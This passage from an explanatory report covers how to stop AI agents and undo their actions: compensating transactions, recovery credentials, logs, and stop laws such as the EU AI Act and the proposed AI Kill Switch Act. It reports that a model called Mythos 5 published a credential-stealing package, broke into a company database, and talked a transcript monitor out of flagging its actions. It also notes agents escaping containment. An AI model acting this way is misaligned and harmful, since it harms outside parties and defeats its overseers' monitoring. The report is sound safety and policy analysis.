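| 1,450 | Published the package, which outside machines had begun to install | The package on PyPI and copies on other people's machines |
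| 1,560 | Used stolen credentials to enter a security company's live database | The same, plus the intrusion |

Halting the model after action 1,450 would still have prevented the intrusion and the second package that the model was preparing when its time ran out. But it would not have withdrawn the first package, whose code could have kept sending credentials to the collection point the model had set up. Revoking the model's PyPI account would have prevented new versions, and PyPI could have stopped further downloads, but neither step would have deleted the copies people had already downloaded.

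Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to inspect them. If so, luck limited the harm, although one company's scanner still leaked the credentials that led to its database. METR has agreed to investigate the incident independently.

A popular package would have spread much further. In an unrelated attack on LiteLLM, a Python package for calling language models, PyPI (2026) quarantined the malicious release 2 hours and 32 minutes after its upload. People install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, and 40–50% of those installations fetch the newest version automatically. That gives

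1,700 × 152 minutes × 0.4 to 0.5 ≈ 103,000 to 129,000 installations

More than half of the delay passed before anyone reported the problem. For a second package in the same attack, reports from people PyPI trusts automatically triggered a quarantine. Users can protect themselves with a "dependency cooldown", a setting that ignores releases younger than a chosen age. With a one-day cooldown, a package that PyPI removes within an hour never reaches them. Security scanners cannot use a cooldown because their job is to look at new packages first.

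### Which actions someone can undo

How much a stop leaves behind depends on the kinds of action the agent has already taken.

| Kind of action | What someone can do afterwards | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Restore the earlier situation at little or no cost | Reserving stock; publishing a package that nobody has downloaded yet |
| Compensable | Take a new action that makes up for the old one, usually at some cost | Charging a card; buying unwanted shares |
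| Irreversible | Limit further harm | Revealing a secret; running code on a stranger's computer |

An action can become harder to undo as time passes. Publishing a software package can't be reversed once somebody has installed it. A shop can usually release a hold on a customer's card without trace, but after collecting the money it has to issue a refund. An operator needs to know how long each action stays reversible. If a warehouse begins packing orders 20 minutes after they arrive, someone who stops the purchasing agent within 5 minutes of an order's arrival has at least 15 minutes left to cancel it.

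A firm can create such a period by delaying certain actions. If outgoing emails wait in a queue for two minutes, an operator who stops the agent in that time can delete them before they are sent. The delay matters little for a purchase order but is less acceptable in a live conversation.

Irreversible actions have to be checked before they run. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier for its high-risk tests to detect attempts to escape the test environment and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks it before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September the company reported that its live monitors reliably caught behaviour like that in the incidents, although it was testing its own product.

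A check can fail if it relies on the agent's explanation. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the actions as allowed. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and gave the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, the rate rose to about 50%. A check on payments should likewise examine the payee and the amount, whatever reason the agent gives.

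### Compensating transactions

Database designers have long dealt with jobs that involve several systems, none of which can undo the whole job. One method is the compensating transaction, a new action that cancels the effect of an earlier one as far as possible. The designer pairs each step with a compensating step before the job runs. If the job fails, a program runs the compensating steps for everything already completed, usually in reverse order.

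Suppose the paper supplier also has an agent, which handles incoming sales. For an order of 40 boxes at $1,200, it takes three steps:

1. Reserve 40 boxes. To compensate, release them.
2. Charge the customer's card $1,200. To compensate, refund it.
3. Tell the warehouse to ship. To compensate, arrange a return.

If the supplier abandons the order after step 2, the program refunds the money and then releases the boxes. It refunds the money first because either action might fail. If the program released the boxes first and the refund then failed, the customer would have paid for paper that the supplier could sell to someone else.

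Compensation rarely restores everything. If the card company keeps a 3% fee, the refund costs the supplier $36, and the customer may wait days for the money. Knight could compensate for its trades only by making opposite ones at whatever prices the market offered, and it lost about 7% of the value of the positions.

The compensating steps also have to be safe to repeat. If the program sends a refund and the connection drops before the answer arrives, the program can't tell whether the refund went through. It can safely retry if each refund has a unique number and the payment service ignores a second request with the same number.

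Some jobs have a point after which finishing is better than going back. Once the boxes are on a lorry to the customer, recalling them may cost more than delivering them. The designer should mark that point too, so nobody has to argue about it during an emergency.

### Stopped between the charge and the shipment

Suppose the supplier stops its agent after it charges the customer but before it sends the shipping instruction. The supplier has the customer's $1,200 and has set aside the boxes, but nobody will send them. What happens next depends on how the operator stops the agent and on exactly what the operator cuts off.

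| What the operator does | Do the boxes ship? | Can the customer get a refund? |
|---|---|---|
| Halts execution by killing the harness | No | Yes, but a person or another program has to start it |
| Revokes the agent's only credential | No, once the services reject it | Not with that credential |
| Revokes only the shipping credential | No | Yes, the harness can issue it |
| Disables the trigger for new orders | Yes, the current order finishes normally | Not needed |
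| Disables the model | Only if the harness can finish without it | Yes, if the harness can issue it without the model |
| Disables the payment connector | Possibly, since the agent can still reach the warehouse | Not through that connector, which other agents may also need |

Disabling the trigger is the weakest way to stop the agent, but it leaves the cleanest result. Killing the harness instead leaves the order half-done, though the tools for repairing it remain available.

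Revoking the only credential causes the most trouble. The payment service needs proof that a refund request comes from the supplier, so if the harness tries to refund the customer after the shipment fails, the payment service refuses that request too. If a token stays valid until it expires, the harness may still ship or refund before then, so staff have to check which happened.

Knight would have faced the same problem on a larger scale. If the exchanges had shut out the whole firm, the faulty router would have stopped trading, but Knight could not have sold the unwanted shares through its own connections. It would have been better to remove only the router's access and leave traders a separate route for selling the shares.

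### A credential and a log for the repair

The supplier can avoid this problem by creating a recovery credential in advance. It should belong to a small program or a named employee, and the agent should not be able to read it. The credential should allow its holder to release reserved stock and refund the agent's charges, up to the original amount and to the original card, but not to make new charges or ship anything. Staff can then revoke all the agent's credentials and still return the customer's money.

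The recovery credential is also a risk, because someone who stole it could refund a thousand valid orders while the boxes were on their way. At $1,200 each, the supplier would have to ask its customers for $1.2 million back. A daily limit on refunds would reduce the risk, as would keeping the credential disabled until a second person approves its use. But if that person can't be reached on a Sunday, customers will have to wait for their refunds, so the drills should include a refund.

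The repair also needs a log. Before each external action, the harness should record what it is about to do, under which order number, and how to compensate for it. It should add the result when the answer arrives. For the supplier's order, the entries might read:

| Time | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:01 | Reserve 40 boxes | Confirmed |
| 14:00:03 | Charge $1,200 | Sent, no answer recorded |
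| 14:00:04 | Administrator kills the harness | |

Without that answer, the recovery program can't tell whether the customer paid, so it has to check the charge with the payment service before doing anything else. If the harness wrote to the log only after each success, the charge would not appear there. The program would then release the boxes, and a customer who had paid would be $1,200 short.

The log has to be stored where the agent can add entries but cannot change or delete them, and it should list external actions separately. Anthropic had kept its transcripts, but its July search missed a set of them, and in August the company found a fourth incident in that set, dating from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, and a first scan marked 9.2 million for closer review by a model. A short list of the outside systems each run had contacted would have made much of that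 search unnecessary, although someone would first have had to realise that the runs could contact outside systems.

A good log would also have shown what needed repair after the package incident. Mythos 5 had registered its own PyPI account with a disposable email address. If PyPI hadn't acted, Anthropic would have had to find the login details in the transcript or ask PyPI to withdraw the package. It would also have needed the location of the collection point, so that someone could shut it down and warn the owners of any credentials there.

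### Stopping at once or letting the agent finish

The supplier also has to choose between an immediate stop and an orderly one, categories 0 and 1 in the machine-safety standard. When the likely costs are known, a simple comparison can settle the choice. An orderly stop is better when

cost of the half-finished work it avoids > harm per minute × extra minutes it takes

Suppose the supplier's agent has six orders in progress and is giving some customers too large a discount, which costs $40 a minute. Stopping it immediately would leave staff to sort out each order by hand at a cost of $15, or $90 in total. Letting it finish the orders would take another 30 seconds and cost $20, so the supplier should wait. At Knight, 30 seconds cost about $5 million. Even if each of the 212 customer orders had needed $1,000 of work after an abrupt stop, the total of $212,000 would have justified a delay of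 only about 1.2 seconds.

The comparison doesn't work when the agent's next action might be irreversible and serious, because the harm could come from that single action instead of building up by the minute. An agent that is about to publish a package or send out customers' records should stop immediately, even if it has been harmless for the past hour.

An orderly stop also depends on the component that carries it out working correctly. Instructing Knight's router to finish its current orders and then shut down would have been disastrous, because the router could not detect when an order was finished. An orderly stop therefore needs a time limit, enforced by a component that does not have the same fault.

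The model may also be an unreliable choice for this job. In July, Anthropic described the package incident as mainly an operational failure. By September it had concluded that Mythos 5 had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that the internet was real. As part of that work, Anthropic replayed the incident from points near the harmful actions and inserted a reminder to leave alone any system that the task had not named. When the reminder was the last thing the model had read, it stopped immediately 90% of the time. When the reminder came three turns earlier, the rate fell to 40%. The result suggests that an agent working on something else can fail to follow an instruction it received only a few steps earlier, although the test used a reminder about scope rather than an order to stop.

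Often the operator can combine the two kinds of stop. The supplier's gateway could immediately refuse all new charges, shipments and messages but still allow refunds, stock releases and log entries. A recovery program would then have a few minutes to settle the open orders before the control plane killed the harness. This works only if the supplier has already separated the agent's permissions by kind of action. If the agent has a single credential for both charges and refunds, the supplier can't block charges without also blocking refunds.

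The decision therefore depends on whether the next action could be irreversible, how fast the harm is growing, how much work is half-finished, and whether something unaffected by the fault can complete or undo that work. In the first minutes of an incident, staff may know only how much work is unfinished. For most office agents that amount is limited, such as six orders at $15 each, but no one can state a limit on the possible harm. Stopping at once is then the safer choice, except where an abrupt halt could injure someone. A log and a recovery credential strengthen the case for stopping at once because they make the unfinished orders cheaper to repair. If they cut the cost from $15 an order to $2, the six orders would cost $12, and the supplier would no longer gain by waiting the extra 30 seconds.

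## Legal duties to be able to stop an AI system

A company that runs an AI agent usually decides whether to build a way to stop it and when to do so. A law can instead require a company to have a way to stop its system, require it to stop the system when a specified danger appears, or let an official order the stop. A law may do one of these without the others, so an official might order a shutdown that the company has no way to carry out, or a company might have a well-tested way to stop its system but no legal duty to use it.

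### The EU's stop button

The best-known legal duty to make an AI system stoppable is in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Under Article 14(4)(e), the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or act as safety components in products such as medical devices. An agent that only orders paper for a firm would almost certainly not count as high-risk, but it would if the firm also used it to rank job applications.

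The duty falls on the provider, the company that supplies the system. Before selling it, the provider must assess in its technical documentation what human oversight measures the system needs, and explain those measures to the deployer in the instructions for use. An introductory passage of the Act adds that a system should have built-in limits that it cannot override. But as Perez points out, the Act does not define a safe state or specify who may stop the system and when. Article 14(4)(e) also sets no time limit for the halt.

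Under Article 26(5), a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Suspending an agent is harder than suspending a program that answers one question at a time, because the agent's scheduled runs may continue after staff stop giving it tasks. The article doesn't specify what a suspension includes, so the deployer's own procedures have to. It also doesn't set conditions for resuming use.

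Neither duty applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

No public authority can stop an AI system directly. A national authority can order the operator to withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, which may include disabling it, but can allow up to 15 working days to comply. In those three weeks, an agent taking 20 actions a minute could take 604,800. The European Commission can also require the provider of a general-purpose model, such as the one behind the purchasing agent, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

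### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez examined forty laws, standards and policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. He counted provisions that let an authority order a halt, oblige a company to carry one out, or require a system to be able to halt.

| Instrument | Main stop provision | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers build in a stop, deployers suspend use, and authorities can order a withdrawal or recall | The running system, or its sale |
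| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people | The running system |
| Vietnam's Law on AI | Developers and providers suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and agencies can require it | The running system, or its sale |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI | The science minister can order an operator to end a violation after an investigation | The service |
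| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Providers stop producing illegal content, and regulators can suspend the service | The service |
| China's 2026 measures on human-like AI | Providers limit or stop a service when they find a major security threat, and regulators can order a stop | The service |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Developers revoke a licensee's right to use a system in certain cases | The licensee's use |

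Under Korea's older act, a company that receives a request for an emergency shutdown must comply unless it has good cause not to, but the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function. A company that never built one might well cite that as good cause. Perez also doubts that the power to request a shutdown would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and has no dedicated staff or procedure.

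He considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete national law because it gives developers, providers and the state responsibilities for stopping AI systems. The main trigger for these responsibilities is a serious incident, so the harm may already be done. For systems that were running before the law took effect, the authorities can also request a suspension if there is a risk of serious harm.

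The proportion of seven in forty depends on what Perez chose to count. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots, and nine are technical standards or corporate frameworks and commitments. If the chatbot laws counted as one instrument and the standards and corporate documents were excluded, the proportion would be 7 in 19, or about 37%. Seven in forty therefore understates how common binding stop requirements are, but only three of the seven apply to a system that is already running. In their safety frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise to delay or withhold models, but not to halt one already in operation.

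### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no AI law that lets anyone order a running system to halt. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to maintain the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it that September.

The main federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House on 23 July. It would cover a company that meets three conditions:

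- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices, or a product that incorporates such a system.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The Department of Homeland Security would revise these definitions every year. The firm with the purchasing agent would not be covered, but the company that supplies its model might be.

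The bill would require a covered company to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Suspending the firm's account would stop its purchasing agent from using the model. But the bill does not require anyone to revoke the agent's key at the paper supplier or end the scripts it has left running.

The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred and consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate. One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The other kinds require no damage, and include interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system hiding its actions from a monitor, and a system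 pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. An agent that changed one of its own safety restrictions without permission could qualify even if it caused no damage.

The bill sets no deadline for the stop itself. After an order, the company must, "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or another technical review. Companies must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. An agent taking 20 actions a minute could take 432,000 actions in that time.

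An appeal would not suspend the order. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and if the department did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. A mistaken order could stand for a week before anyone at the department had to decide on it. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

A company that broke the rules on emergency orders would risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day. A company earning $500 million a year from its model takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it could not afford to refuse for long. One earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and might pay the penalty to stay online, unless the attorney general persuaded a court to intervene.

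The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that a repeat of the Hugging Face intrusion would apparently not trigger the emergency power, even though the sponsors cited the intrusion as a reason for the bill. A repeat might still count as a covered incident, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", which could include agents that escape during an evaluation. Congress could resolve this by limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment.

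The bill was still in committee at the end of August, according to PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*. IT Brew reports that a Senate bill announced in September also proposes an "emergency button" for shutting down AI systems.

### Official guidance on agent incidents

Official guidance gives more practical detail than any of these laws, but it is voluntary. On 16 October 2026, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. The guidance's title refers to "super intelligence" because a recent executive order tells agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

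According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the containment setup. Developers should give agents as little access as possible, run them on single-use machines, and allow only approved network connections through a monitored gateway. When an agent goes wrong, the system should shut down the affected run automatically and pause similar agents while investigators check whether they were involved. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that the agencies want shutdown policies for cases where a monitor fails or someone tampers with it, an approach close to failing closed.

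The advice is to revoke the credentials that the agent accessed, not just those its operator gave it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, worked largely with other people's keys. Developers should also rebuild compromised environments and remove any back doors or hidden communication channels.

Investigators will need the model's weights and intermediate versions, the test environment, and tamper-evident logs. The logs should include actions that a control blocked, because a blocked attempt may be the first sign of what the agent was trying to do. People should verify the key facts, and developers should have models from a different family cross-check them, because a related model might share the blind spots of the one under investigation.

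The practices call for preparing with drills and independent auditors. Before a restart, developers should rebuild from verified copies and confirm that the monitors, permissions and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it, and record the risk that remains. For incidents during training, the agencies recommend recovering in a way that does not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. OpenAI faced this problem after July, when it found that training had rewarded its agents for improvising ways to communicate.

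The practices define a control incident narrowly. Only "uninstructed" actions count, and the agencies treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed. If the purchasing agent ordered ten thousand boxes because of instructions in a hostile email, the order would not be a control incident, although the containment steps would still help against such an agent. The chief operating officer of Mitiga objects to this definition in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He also notes that the recommended monitoring leaves out accounts and tokens, which a working agent uses to act on other systems. His company is a security vendor and has an interest in the subject, but the omission matters to any firm that has to find and revoke an agent's credentials.

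He also recommends keeping audit logs for longer, because victims may learn of an intrusion late. He says OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there. By then, a firm that deletes its logs after 30 days would have none from the time of the breach.

CISA, the NSA and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK had published broader guidance in the spring, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, for organisations that use agents (CISA, 2026). It tells these organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency (quoted in the newsletter TinyFish).

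According to the law firm Reed Smith, the guidance advises organisations to build human control points into an agent's work rather than let the agent decide when to consult a person. It also says they should prevent agents from changing their own permissions, test agents in a separate environment, and then widen their access in stages. To provide evidence, organisations should combine the logs of individual agents into one readable record that includes tool use and reasoning. These measures limit what an agent can do before it is stopped and help staff understand afterwards what it did.

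NIST acknowledges that official advice on how to stop an AI agent is unfinished. In its report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST concludes that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can reach several services. It also lists credential revocation among the areas that need more work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

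Voluntary advice can gain legal force indirectly. Lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the October practices to become the benchmark for whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. A company that had never run a drill might then have to explain why in court if its agent harmed a supplier.

### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Whether new duties would help depends on why harmful systems keep running now. Perez investigated this with the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his method. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each coded the remaining 1,400 independently. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, which left 1,213.

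For each incident, the models recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether a stop would have been feasible. Where a stop was feasible but none existed, the final coding shows whether the technology or the authority to use it was missing. Perez fixed the questions before the coding began, and he fixed the rules for settling disagreements before applying them to the full set.

| Outcome | Incidents |
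|---|---|
| A company withdrew or suspended the system | 76 |
| An agency or the executive ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut the system off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff worked in real time | 32 |
| No stop: one was available but nobody used it | 340 |
| No stop: the means existed but the authority was missing | 506 |
| No stop: the technology was missing | 126 |
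| Total | 1,213 |

The three kinds of "no stop" add up to 972 cases, or 80%. A legal duty to build a stop would mainly help in the 126 cases where the technology was missing, and a legal power to order one would mainly help in the 506 where the authority was missing. In the other 340, somebody could already have acted, so drills, alerts and clear responsibility would have been more useful than a new law on kill switches.

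Where a stop was possible but absent, authority was missing in 87% of the cases that did not involve agents, but in only 14% of those that did. However, the figure for agents is based on just 35 cases. The technology was missing in 30 of them, and only 6 of those 30 involved software agents. Most of the other 24 involved vehicles or robots, and a case such as a car failing to detect a lorry in time offers little guidance on how to stop a purchasing agent.

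The two models often disagreed. They gave the same answer on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, and on feasibility in 60%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, particularly when most answers are "no stop". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Perez reports a kappa of 0.46 for what stopped the system, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 63% agreement, and only 0.32 for feasibility. He resolved the disagreements under his rules, deciding those about agents and physical harm himself. He rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed 5 of them, so agreement between the models doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

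Perez's definition of a stop is also a problem. It excludes withdrawing a system after the harm is complete, so a shopping mall that put its security robots away within days of one hitting a child counts as "no stop". Yet he gives Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian as an example of a stop. The distinction may be that Uber interrupted a continuing programme, but the mall seems to have done the same.

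The finding that authority was usually missing depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez treated deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps, although he accepts that reliably screening such content in advance is not technically feasible. If 190 of the 506 cases coded as legal gaps were counted as technical gaps instead, the two categories would be equal at 316 each. He does not say how many of the 506 fall under the rule, but 236 of them are informational harms, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

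The database also misses stops that prevented harm, because nobody reports harm that didn't happen. The 80% figure therefore does not measure the chance that a stop will fail. The records end in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, and include only two cases in which a system resisted being stopped. In one of them, a robotaxi drove away from a police officer.

### Who should be able to order a shutdown

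Supporters of a mandatory stop mechanism argue that companies should have one in place before an emergency. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, says that companies should never deploy advanced models "without a reliable off switch". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) argues for emergency protocols because failures could spread as essential services come to depend on AI.

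That dependence also makes a shutdown dangerous, because a hospital or power company could lose a model it relies on after an incident at another customer. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the House bill raised concerns about business continuity. The bill partly addresses them by directing the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require lesser measures, such as slowing a model or moving customers to an earlier version.

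Critics also doubt that a shutdown is practical. Jason Rebholz, co-founder of the security company Evoke Security, compared a universal switch to shutting down the internet globally in comments to IT Brew. His objection is sound for open-weight models but weaker against the House bill, which would require each large company to stop only its own systems. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that a capable model might disable the switch or copy itself elsewhere. The bill leaves any protection against either to later rules.

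Deciding who should have the authority to stop an agent is the harder problem. When a vendor's agent misbehaves inside a customer's software, the vendor can withdraw the model, but the customer knows which orders are half-finished. A federal official knows less than either and may hear about the incident last, since companies would have 15 days to report it. In most incidents, the official could add little to a competent company's response. The official's power to order a stop would matter when a company refused to stop a profitable system, or when several companies had to act together and none wanted to go first.

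Officials have ordered shutdowns even without a statute, as the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. The bill would at least require a defined incident, a proportionate response, an audit and a route to court. As the bill is worded, the narrow jailbreak reported in June would probably not have qualified as a covered incident. But the bill would not repeal the export controls that the government used, so officials could still use those controls, which have fewer conditions.

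Perez would separate the duty to prepare a stop from the power to order one. Companies would have to maintain a stop at every point where an agentic system can be halted, and a public authority could order emergency interruptions at the infrastructure level. Regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence. Perez also wants fallbacks that don't depend on AI in case the stop fails. The duty to prepare is easier to defend, because a tested stop is useful to a company even if no official ever orders its use. It would also make an official order less disruptive, since a company that can suspend one account has less reason to withdraw the model from everyone.
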